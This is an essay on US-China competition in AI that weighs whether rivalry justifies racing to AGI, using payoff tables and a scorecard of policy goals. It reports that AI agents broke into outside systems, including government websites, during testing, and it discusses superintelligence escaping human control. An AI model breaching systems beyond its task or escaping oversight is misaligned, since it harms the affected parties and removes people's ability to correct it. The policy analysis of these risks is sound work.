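# Competing with China in AI without racing to AGI

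## The rivalry and the argument for racing

The United States and China are strategic rivals in artificial intelligence (AI). *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a history by the AI news site Transformer, dates American worry about losing the contest to 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Since then, many people in Washington and Silicon Valley have concluded from the rivalry that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, and therefore as fast as it can. AGI means AI at least as good as the most competent humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The argument from rivalry to racing depends on at least four premises, and a state can accept the rivalry while rejecting any one of them.

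### Frontier models and AGI

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Developers build one from compute (the computing power of specialised chips), data, and algorithms, the procedures by which a model learns from the data. The model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict what comes next in a vast body of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The second main stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the procedure reinforces the behaviour that scores well. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, credits this stage with teaching models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful and honest assistants. Models also use compute after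 training, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes significant recent gains to systems that use more of it for intermediate steps before they answer.

The finished model is a file of numbers, so a thief can copy it. That makes it harder to keep from a rival than chips, which are scarce physical goods that a government can stop at a border.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that more data and compute have steadily improved AI performance for at least a decade. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 AI experts estimated a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and estimates have since moved sharply earlier. Superintelligence, the stage beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all cognitive tasks. The time between the two might be short if AI systems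 speed up the development of their own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. In its extreme form, an "intelligence explosion", each generation of AI quickly builds a better one.

States care about such systems because they might affect growth and military power. More than half of the surveyed experts saw at least an even chance that technology would be advancing over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming humans at most tasks. Sceptics reply that even brilliant inventions have to go through procurement, production and training before they change anything. But a government can worry about a rival developing them first even if it is unsure of the experts' forecast.

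### What makes the rivalry real

The rivalry is real, not something AI companies made up to sell their products. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that the compute installed in the United States in 2027 will be about seven times what Chinese firms can use if Washington takes a transactional line, and about twelve times if it strictly enforces its chip controls. Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report on the security implications of trade with China. The Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* describes a Chinese strategy of using technology to modernise the armed forces rapidly, and large exercises around Taiwan that included China's coast guard for the first time. The Commission's job is to look for threats, which helps explain its tone, but Taiwan is also central to the supply of advanced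 chips, and a crisis there would affect the AI industry at once. The two countries compete for customers too. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already make wide use of Chinese open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download) because they are cheap, easy to customise and close to the frontier. Magnier's *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI* (2026) reports that witnesses told a House committee that decades of technology theft had strengthened Beijing, though others at the hearing cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

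All of this would be true if nobody had ever heard of AGI.

### From rivalry to racing

The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the reasoning that leads from there to a race. They oppose racing, as their title makes plain, but the reconstruction is a generous one. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. It is technically feasible to build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.
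3. A state's security and prosperity depend crucially on who gains that advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing to AGI, or is likely to.

Therefore, the state should race to AGI.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define an actor as racing if its actions on frontier AI are driven mainly by the goal of speeding up its own AI development to reach AGI before others. Such an actor avoids anything that might slow its own frontier work, including rules and voluntary restraint, and tries to slow its competitors. Fast progress alone is therefore not racing. A country could have the best laboratories in the world and still hold back a model that its testers distrust, whereas a racing country would put speed ahead of caution when the two conflict.

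The argument depends mostly on its second premise. This premise is based on the idea that AGI could automate most labour, that large numbers of AGI systems working together could massively accelerate science and industry, and that a big enough economic and technological lead becomes a military one. Without it, there may still be excellent reasons to want better AI than China has, but there is no point at which one country wins. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put it, "there is no GDP race". Losing also becomes far less frightening, since a country that falls behind can catch up.

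So where might someone who takes the rivalry seriously get off?

Some people reject the first premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong" (quoted in Transformer). Later evidence counts against that judgement. METR, an outside evaluator with access to internal data at Anthropic, a leading American developer, estimates in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. The public cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also doesn't show when AGI will arrive. Still, recent events support this premise more than they support the other three.

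One can expect AGI soon and still doubt that it would bring domination. A very advanced system might overwhelm a country armed with today's AI, but the leader's actual rival would have a system only slightly worse than its own. The advantage would then depend on the size of the gap, and a lead of a few months might not be worth much. Rhodium Group treats this as the central question in the current fight over technology controls, asking whether full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their successors unaided, would give the front-runner a decisive lead or have gradual effects. Jensen Huang of Nvidia takes the gradual view. Nvidia has an interest in selling chips to China, so his argument should be examined closely, though that interest is no reason to think it false.

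The third premise is harder to refute, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not dispute it. Few Americans would be comfortable with a Chinese government that could dominate everyone else. But the premise assumes that whoever builds the decisive system will also control it. Rendall and colleagues point out that a superintelligence that escaped human control might itself become dominant, in which case it would matter little which country had built it.

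The fourth premise, a factual claim about China, is contested. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing along different lines from American ones, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of what Beijing wants. If no rival is racing towards AGI, the argument for urgency fails even if the other three premises are true.

One can also accept all four premises and still decline to race, because they cover what a state stands to gain or lose by coming first but not the dangers of the race itself. The argument therefore needs a fifth premise, that the dangers of racing are smaller than the dangers of losing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum focus their criticism here. They grant the first four premises for the sake of argument and use payoff tables to argue that racing is in nobody's interest.

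Supporters of racing argue that if AGI would cure diseases and raise living standards, every year of delay harms people it could have helped. They also argue that speed may reduce safety less than it seems to, because research on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, may depend on having advanced systems to study and to use as researchers. If so, slowing frontier development would also slow safety work. The prospect of an intelligence explosion adds urgency because it makes it more believable that AGI will arrive soon and that one side could gain a decisive lead. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes a different argument for speed, which doesn't depend on one side dominating the other. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), she locates much of the danger in the long period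 of uncertainty before AGI arrives, when states are most likely to misjudge one another. Getting through that period faster might then be safer. Miles Brundage replies in the same collection that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners, which could lead to accidents, misuse or war.

### Who argues for racing, and who stops short

The best-known statement of the case for racing is Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a decisive economic and military advantage, that Beijing would eventually recognize AGI's importance, and that the survival of the free world depended on the outcome. He called for a trillion-dollar build-out of compute and energy. He considered the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful", in a passage quoted in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's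 Dilemma*.

The argument gained official backing a few months later, in November 2024, when USCC advised Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, a reference to the American wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. This was the first of ten key recommendations, out of 32 in all, in a report that all twelve commissioners voted to approve. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and would provide the money. It would also direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", a priority label that obliges suppliers to fill those orders ahead of others. The Commission itself wrote of "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which it defined as systems that would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. That definition is already close to superintelligence.

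The Commission's more recent requests on AI have been more modest. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary of the November 2026 report, lists requests to make exporters of advanced AI chips certify that sales to China do not crowd out American needs, and to have Chinese open-weight models independently reviewed for security in sensitive uses, but does not mention a crash programme for AGI.

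The race argument has long had commercial uses. Transformer reports that in 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American spy agencies of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars of public money so that OpenAI could match it, and that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. Aschenbrenner went on to found a hedge fund that invests in energy, chips and data centres. These interests are relevant when the same people supply the evidence, but they do not refute any of the four premises.

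Many people accept that the United States and China are rivals in AI but reject the conclusion that the United States should race to AGI, and they disagree among themselves. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, wants to beat China by getting the world to run on American technology, which is also an aim of the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2024 that a coalition of democracies should scale up quickly and deny its rivals chips. By September 2026 he was calling on the industry to slow down, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). He wanted to control the pace of frontier development while holding China back with strict limits on chips. Rendall and colleagues argue that the United States should focus on AI safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking a race that China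 does not yet seem determined to run.

### Other ways to compete, and two kinds of risk

A state that declines to race to AGI can still compete in four ways. It can use existing models to grow richer and stronger through diffusion, the spread of AI into productive use across the economy. Its armed forces can use existing systems in intelligence, planning and weapons without waiting for AGI. Export controls can slow a rival, and so preserve a lead, by denying it advanced chips, the equipment to make them and rented access to them. Better security can protect models from theft and from distillation, the training of a rival model on a stronger model's outputs. People who favor racing can support all four measures too. Slowing a competitor is one of their priorities, so an official who wants to win the race may vote for the same chip ban as one who wants to make it safe to slow down.

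These strategies carry different kinds of risk. One is misalignment, where an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. In the extreme case, humans lose control of it. Lau and colleagues report that in September 2026, AI companies disclosed new cases of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, breaching outside computer systems, including government websites, during testing. If nobody intended the break-ins, they are small-scale examples of misalignment.

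Accident risk is the risk of harm from error, malfunction or misplaced reliance, whether or not the system has aims of its own. Here Rendall and colleagues draw on the strategist Kenneth Payne's discussion of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Payne suggests that an AI adviser built to assume that the other side always acts rationally might have made mistakes that the American and Soviet officials avoided. The adviser would have had no hidden goal and would have stayed under human control. The harm would have come from leaders trusting it in a situation it was not fit to judge. A military can run that risk with quite modest AI, years before anyone builds AGI.

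## Deciding what winning means

A government needs to know what it wants from competing with China before it can sensibly choose between racing to AGI and competing in other ways. Winning might mean reaching AGI first, selling the most AI, getting the most productivity out of it, fielding the stronger military, setting the world's technical standards, or keeping one's own systems secure and under control. Most politicians would like all six, but the goals differ greatly in how fast they require a country to advance frontier AI, and a country can lead on one while falling behind on another.

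### What American officials call winning

The main official text is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published that July with "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its opening paragraph describes "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence" and compares it with the space race. The plan comes closest to defining winning when it claims that having the largest "AI ecosystem" will let a country set the world's standards and make it richer and militarily stronger. The introduction never mentions AGI.

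The rest of the plan is less clear about what winning means. The White House writes that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world", which sounds like a contest between frontier models, but also that it must lead in applying them. It blames slow adoption by large organisations, more than any shortage of models, for holding AI back. It also wants to export the whole AI "stack" (chips, models, software, applications and standards) to every country willing to join an American alliance. Officials could quote the plan to support either a crash programme for AGI or putting today's models into hospitals. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council complained that nobody had named the race's destination, so Americans would struggle to tell when they had won.

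David Sacks, who signed the plan as the White House's AI adviser, did set a threshold for winning of 80%, but sources quote him differently on what it measures. According to the Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation*, he told a Pittsburgh audience in 2025 that if American companies had 80% of the AI market in five years, "it means we won". MeriTalk quotes him as referring to American technology making up 80% of global compute, while Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, quote him as referring to 80% of the world using the American stack. These tests measure sales, installed hardware and users, so a country could pass one and fail another.

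Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan agrees that "the metric is market share". In Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025), he suggests counting tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write. This is hard to do for Chinese systems because a company that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own servers doesn't have to report its use to anyone.

Market share is a sensible goal if no single model will dominate. Sacks wrote in August 2025 that five major American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) concluded from this that domination by one model now looked far-fetched.

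During 2026 officials talked more about the frontier. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in May that keeping the lead over China was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). By June he was calling China getting ahead the "biggest risk" (Seth, 2026, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In July the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which took first place on Frontend Code Arena, a leaderboard for coding the visible part of websites. Sacks blamed American regulation, writing, "This is how you lose the AI race" (Axios, 2026, *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation*). He seems to have retreated from market share to leaderboards as the measure of winning, though perhaps only partly, because Kimi K3 also threatened American sales. It cost roughly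 40% less than its American rivals, and Moonshot planned to publish its weights.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). More than two months later, Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies still wrote "AI" and that people still disagreed about what the new term meant. A goal such as "dominance in superintelligence" could now mean selling more chatbots or building a machine smarter than any human, so anyone drafting a strategy should specify which they mean.

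### How much speed each goal needs

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made reaching AGI first the goal in 2024, when it recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI. Of the six goals, only this one has a plausible finish line, and even that may be blurry. Models improve by degrees, so Michael Froman asks in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* how anyone would know that one had crossed it. Measuring success would require an agreed test of nearly all cognitive work. Coming second would be a disaster if the first AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage. If it doesn't, and the rival reaches AGI six months later, Froman wonders what could happen in those months to put the winner in a different category. Pursuing this goal means advancing frontier AI as fast as a country can. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the belief that motivates the race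 also makes it extremely dangerous, because a state that expects its rival to gain a decisive military advantage has a reason to fight before that happens.

Market share has thresholds, such as Sacks's 80%, but reaching one isn't a permanent win, because customers can leave. Law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) point out in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that AI products have few of the network effects that keep people on a social network, and that users increasingly switch models for cost and convenience. Second place would mean lost sales and influence, and some countries might come to depend on Chinese suppliers, but America could win customers back. The models have to be good enough to sell, which is easier than being first to AGI. Price, reliability and customers' trust in the seller matter too. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, saw a tension between announcing that America seeks "dominance"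 and asking allies to build on American technology. Aiming for market share also doesn't settle export policy. Dario Amodei objects that chips America sells to China can improve the Chinese models that compete with American ones, while Krishnan replies that the sales take revenue from Huawei.

The technology writer Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, would rather "win the AI future" than win the AI race. He wants America to expand its power supply, revive manufacturing and get companies and workers to use AI. The natural measure of success is growth in output per hour across the economy, especially outside the technology industry. This contest has no end, and a country that becomes 2% richer is better off even if its rival becomes 3% richer. A country also has little need to advance the frontier quickly as long as most firms have yet to make good use of the models they can already buy.

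Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives the bluntest military definition of winning. When he ordered AI into a variety of military systems, he said that "speed wins" and that moving too slowly was riskier than "imperfect alignment" (quoted in Arbel and Tokson). A possible measure comes from the Action Plan, in which the White House told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in national security. But adoption is only a proxy for what one side can do that the other can't stop. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) gives the example of Chinese cyberattacks on American weapons and infrastructure that American systems could neither detect nor counter. A gap like that would be disastrous in a war, while a slightly worse planning tool would be a minor disadvantage. Neither side can win permanently here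 either, unless it permanently disables the other, which Arbel and Tokson say would take conquest, widespread destruction or a credible threat of annihilation. The speed Hegseth wants is largely speed in getting AI into service, and better procurement might help with that more than a better model would.

The White House also wants to set standards and norms. In the Action Plan, it told the State and Commerce departments to counter authoritarian influence in international bodies, and it complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. One could count how many proposals from each side become international standards and how many governments follow them. The contest over a single standard ends when a committee votes, but new standards keep coming up. The harm from losing can last for years, since manufacturers build their products around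 whatever standard exists. This goal takes diplomats, engineers who attend meetings, and products that other countries want. A few extra months at the frontier would help only a little.

Keeping one's own systems secure and under control differs from the other goals because both countries can succeed at it. Arbel and Tokson propose an American leadership defined by effectiveness and safety. Bessent moved some way towards this goal in November 2026, when he said that talks with China would cover "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that the two countries would go on competing. A country could measure its success by tracking failures in testing, agents that exceed their instructions and thefts of models. The work has no end point, and ranking the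 two countries means little, because a safe Chinese system does not make an American one less safe, while a Chinese system that escaped control might hurt everybody. The goal favours slower frontier work wherever testing cannot keep up, but a country still cannot fall far behind, since defending a network against an opponent's AI may take AI of similar quality.

### One race or several

In *The Myth of the AI Race* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, argues that the picture of a single finish line is misleading because the contest is splitting into separate domains. These include the best models, the chips and data centres that run them, the worldwide adoption of each country's technology and standards, and the use of AI in physical things such as robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. A lead in one domain does not automatically carry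 over to another. Kahl therefore expects an "asymmetric" bipolarity, in which American firms lead in advanced AI services while Chinese firms spread slightly weaker, cheaper technology around the world and build it into machines.

Kahl cites evidence that the best Chinese models are already nearly as good as the best American ones for routine work such as translation, summaries and ordinary code. He also cites Trump's decision in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, Nvidia's second most powerful chip. He thinks the decision makes a divided outcome more likely. He concludes that the United States should prepare for a long competition and work with China on the risks they share.

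Kahl and Jim Mitre of RAND, a policy research organisation, had earlier listed five races: to innovate at the frontier, to bring AI into national security, to bring it into the economy, to build the technology the rest of the world runs on, and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which a country wins by staying out of it. They thought the United States narrowly led the first race but was in a far more precarious position in the other four. The Pentagon buys slowly and often cannot get the latest models early. American investment goes where customers are wealthy, which leaves much of Africa, Asia and Latin America to Chinese suppliers with "good enough" systems.

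### A scorecard

Current figures, though limited, support Kahl's view. On the frontier, Sacks estimated in January 2026 that America led by about six months in models, two years in chips and five years in chipmaking equipment, according to Shortform (2026), a service that summarises podcasts. The robot counts below are the ones Froman cites, and they match those of the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body.

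| If winning means | United States | China | Whose figure | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being closest to AGI, judged by the best models | About six months ahead, January 2026 | First place in front-end coding, July 2026 | Sacks, via Shortform; Arena, via Axios | United States, narrowly |
| Market share, judged by the compute a country's firms control | About 70% of the world's | About 10% | Kahl, January 2026 | United States, easily |
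| Market share, judged by tokens | No reliable count | No reliable count | Krishnan's proposal | Unknown |
| Productivity, judged by industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 | International Federation of Robotics, via Froman | China, easily |

By the measure in the compute row, the United States has nearly won, or has won already, without anyone building AGI. Sacks said that America would have won if its technology made up 80% of global compute. American firms already control about 70%, and data centres elsewhere also run on Nvidia chips, so the share that uses American technology must be higher.

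China leads in robots by almost nine to one, but robots are an input, and a country can install many of them without raising output per worker much. The Chinese scholar Jiang Yuhao argues that heavy corporate spending on AI has not produced broad efficiency gains outside the information technology sector, especially in America, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). If Jiang is right, neither country has made much progress on productivity itself.

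The other three definitions lack public numbers for a fair comparison. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability, but that is a judgement about institutions, and the assessments the White House ordered are not public. Someone would have to decide which standards matter before counting them. American companies have a poor public record on security and control. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's finding that three Chinese developers used roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to extract more than 16 million exchanges from its models. But a longer list of American failures may only mean that American companies disclose more of them.

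### Whether the frontier decides the rest

The scorecard treats its rows as separate contests, but supporters of racing can fairly reply that the first row might decide all the others. A country that had AGI first could use it to design robots, plan factories, write military software and build the next model. Amodei makes a military version of this argument in an essay that Bauschard quotes. He writes that if Chinese developers took the lead and kept control of their systems, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

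Arbel and Tokson concede that recursive self-improvement could give one country a durable lead, but they doubt it will. They argue that technological research usually runs into diminishing returns, and that the bottlenecks would shift to hardware, industrial capacity and electricity, where China may have the advantage. METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before is evidence against diminishing returns, at least for now, but not against the bottlenecks. Suppose the United States reached AGI six months before China. At 2024 rates, American factories would install about 17,000 robots in those six months and Chinese factories nearly 150,000. AGI would have to speed up American installation almost ninefold just to match China's rate, and would have to do so before China had AGI of its own.

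The reply is strongest for contests that software alone can win, such as cyberattacks. These need no new factories, so a frontier lead might turn into a real advantage very quickly. Drones fall somewhere in between because, as Bauschard points out, someone has to find the minerals, make the parts and train the units. He also asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make manufacturing, energy and alliances irrelevant. The more decisive the frontier is, the more a country needs to meet the goal of control before reaching it.

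Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman suggest a way to plan without settling the matter. In a *Foreign Affairs* article summarised by Observatorio Global UDLAP, they recommend using the most likely future as a base case and testing the strategy against more dangerous ones. A government that chose market share would have to ask whether its plan could survive if a six-month lead at the frontier proved decisive. If it chose to reach AGI first instead, it would have to consider whether the risks would still seem worth taking if all it gained was a better product for half a year.

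## Does rivalry make racing the best choice?

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers a simple test of whether rivalry makes racing to AGI the best choice. Each country can either race or hold back, which here means only refusing to put speed ahead of caution at the frontier. This gives four possible results, each of which can be scored from one country's point of view. If racing scores higher whatever the rival does, then it is that country's best choice.

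### From a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin by scoring the outcomes as a supporter of racing would. A country gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. If the United States expects China to hold back, racing gives it 4 instead of 3. If it expects China to race, racing gives it 2 instead of 0. China faces the same scores, so the result is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both countries race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

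They then cut the score for a mutual race from 2 to 1, because racing adds to the risk of catastrophe. Next they cut the score for racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner might not gain a decisive strategic advantage. Finally they raise the score for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because countries that cooperate could make AI safer and war less likely.

| Scores | Race alone | Both hold back | Both race | Hold back alone | Best if the rival holds back | Best if the rival races |
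|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Counting the added risk | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Race | Race |
| Doubting decisive advantage | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Either | Race |
| Adding gains from cooperation | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Hold back | Race |

Even under the scores that reflect doubt about decisive advantage, a country never does worse by racing than by holding back, and sometimes does better. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that racing is "no longer the dominant strategy", which is technically right because the two choices tie at 3 if the rival holds back. But if the rival races, racing scores 1 and holding back scores 0. Game theorists call this weak dominance, and it means that an official with any doubt that Beijing will hold back should still race.

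Adding gains from cooperation turns the game into a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma. Hunters can catch a stag only together, but each can catch a rabbit alone, so each wants to hunt the stag only if the others will. Suppose China will race with probability p whatever the United States does. Holding back is then worth 5(1 − p) to the United States and racing is worth 3 − 2p, so holding back is better as long as p is below two thirds. This result depends on giving a score of 5 to the outcome where both countries hold back. Someone who doubts that Beijing would make or keep an agreement has no reason to score that outcome above 3, and at 3 racing is weakly dominant.

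Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their scores matters. This calculation also relies on the sizes of the scores, so "two thirds" illustrates how the argument works and isn't an estimate.

Without the gains from cooperation, the case against racing requires that restraint makes the rival less likely to race, that joining a race is worse than losing it, or both.

### Whether restraint changes what the rival does

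Governments watch each other, so one country's choice can affect another's. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country that races gives its rival a reason to fear domination and may convince it that mutual restraint is hopeless. The expectation of a race could then be self-fulfilling. A country that holds back can also use deterrence or offer an agreement to keep its rival from racing.

To find how much US restraint would need to influence China, let a be the probability that China races if the United States holds back, and b the probability that China races if the United States races. With scores of 3, 3, 1 and 0, holding back has an expected score of 3(1 − a), and racing has an expected score of 3(1 − b) + b, or 3 − 2b. Holding back is therefore better when a is less than two thirds of b.

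Suppose b is 0.9, so that China would almost certainly answer an American race with its own. If American restraint cuts the probability of a Chinese race to 0.4, holding back is worth 1.8 and racing 1.2. If restraint cuts it only to 0.7, holding back is worth 0.9, and racing is better. Restraint is therefore the better choice here only if it reduces the chance of a Chinese race by more than a third.

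Restraint could strongly influence China's choice only if China can see it, believes it will last and has time to respond. It would have little effect on a government already determined to race for its own reasons, or on one with no interest in AGI. The argument for restraint works best for a rival that would rather not race but would if provoked. Whether China fits that description has to be settled with evidence rather than a payoff table.

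Restraint might even backfire. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) describes a situation called "Subversion", in which it is rational for the leading state to pause, but the trailing state sees a chance to overtake and races. Supporters of racing have reason to press this point, because the United States is ahead.

### Whether a mutual race is worse than losing

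In a footnote, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that human extinction may be much worse than a rival gaining a decisive advantage. They leave this possibility out of their tables, but it could change the game completely. Suppose the scores are again 3, 3, 1 and 0, except that a mutual race now scores −1 instead of 1. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and −1 by racing. If China holds back, the two choices still tie. Holding back is then weakly dominant, so the United States no longer needs to predict what China will do.

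The same thing happens if losing is less bad than the tables assume. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the winner's score because AGI may not bring domination, but they leave the loser's score at 0. That seems inconsistent, because the loser has less to fear if the winner can't dominate it. Raising the loser's score to 2 would make holding back weakly dominant even if a mutual race still scored 1, so the tables understate their case.

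A supporter of racing who believes in decisive advantage would raise the score for racing alone back to 4. Combined with −1 for a mutual race, this produces a game of chicken, in which each country wants to race if the other holds back and to hold back if the other races. A country that convinces its rival it will race regardless can then race alone. So a government could agree that a mutual race would be a catastrophe and still race early and openly, hoping to deter its rival.

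To judge whether a mutual race is worse than losing, the United States has to weigh the danger that a second racer adds against its better chance of winning if it races. Staying out would avoid only that added danger, because China could still lose control of its AI while racing alone, and Americans would suffer from that too.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* presents a model in which the first country to build superintelligence determines the outcome, and the chance of losing control of it is the same whether one country races or two. If the rival races in this model, joining in is always better. If the rival holds back, holding back too is better when the chance of losing control exceeds W / (W + D), where W is the gain from winning and D is the size of the loss from doom. That threshold is 10% if D is nine times W, and 50% if the two are equal. Above it, the game is a stag hunt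 rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose to China, so fearing that loss more cannot turn the stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, though it does make a country want more assurance that the other side is holding back.

According to a correction in the comments on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, the loser's AI might also escape control and cause a disaster. If each country's project carries an independent 10% risk of doom, running both raises the total risk to 19%. Under the model's other assumptions, a country is better off letting its rival race alone if doom is more than ten times as bad as losing. Whether a government accepts that ratio depends on whether it sees Chinese domination as a terrible defeat or as something close to the end of the world.

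Roussel and colleagues model the extra danger differently. In their model, a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they base on expert surveys. A state that pauses is slower but might still win, and if it does, its system is safe. Their formulas give the following thresholds for two equally matched states. Pausing is the better choice when the harm from a catastrophe, divided by the benefit of a safe win, exceeds the threshold.

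| Assumptions | If the rival holds back | If the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage cut to 0.7, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

The threshold of 8.9 is high because joining the race greatly improves a state's chance of coming first while adding little risk. If a state pauses while its rival races, it has an 18% chance of coming first, and the overall risk of catastrophe is about 12%. If it races too, its chance of coming first rises to 50% and the risk rises to only 15%. Greater uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the threshold, because a sprint is then less likely to decide who wins.

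Roussel and colleagues present this as a case for a moratorium, but their pausing state still competes and sometimes wins. It seems more like a careful competitor than a country that has stopped. A state that stopped would give up its 18%, so the numbers support careful competition more strongly than a moratorium.

### How much trust restraint requires

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and well informed. Under these assumptions, a country trying to win the race would face three dangers in turn.

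The first risk is a pre-emptive attack by the rival, perhaps on data centres or chip factories. The rival might not attack if it could steal the research and keep up, but then the leader would have no lead. If the leader survived this stage, it might lose control of the system. Only very rapid progress could put one country so far ahead of every other country's military and AI systems, and such progress is also the hardest to control. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely losing control is. Finally, even a perfectly controlled system would give the few people in charge of it a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so a race meant to protect American democracy from Chinese authoritarianism could lead to a coup in the United States.

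They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma. In their scoring, each country gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. (Their printed table matches these scores only if the column player's payoff is read first. The usual reading would make holding back the best choice even against a racing rival, which contradicts their text.) With these scores, a country should hold back unless the chance of its rival racing is above eight ninths, or about 89%. This is why they think an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

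The conclusion depends mostly on the 10, and an example from the same paper shows how easily that conclusion can change. Suppose American officials are 90% sure they could control superintelligence, think there is a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't, and count Chinese domination as no better than losing control. Building carries a 10% risk of the worst outcome and holding back a 20% risk, so they build. They would hold back only if they could get the chance of China building it below 10%. An agreement that satisfied people who would tolerate an 89% chance of China building it would fall far short for these officials.

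In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) leave open which game the two countries are playing. In their model, the first country to reach AGI gets a payoff of A and the other gets B. Two countries moving at the same speed each have a 50% chance of being first, while a careful country facing a faster one has a smaller chance, x. If either country accelerates, both lose c because of the added risk. Before subtracting c, a country that speeds up against a careful rival gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) on average. If that gain is greater than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, neither country has a reason to speed up as long as the other holds back.

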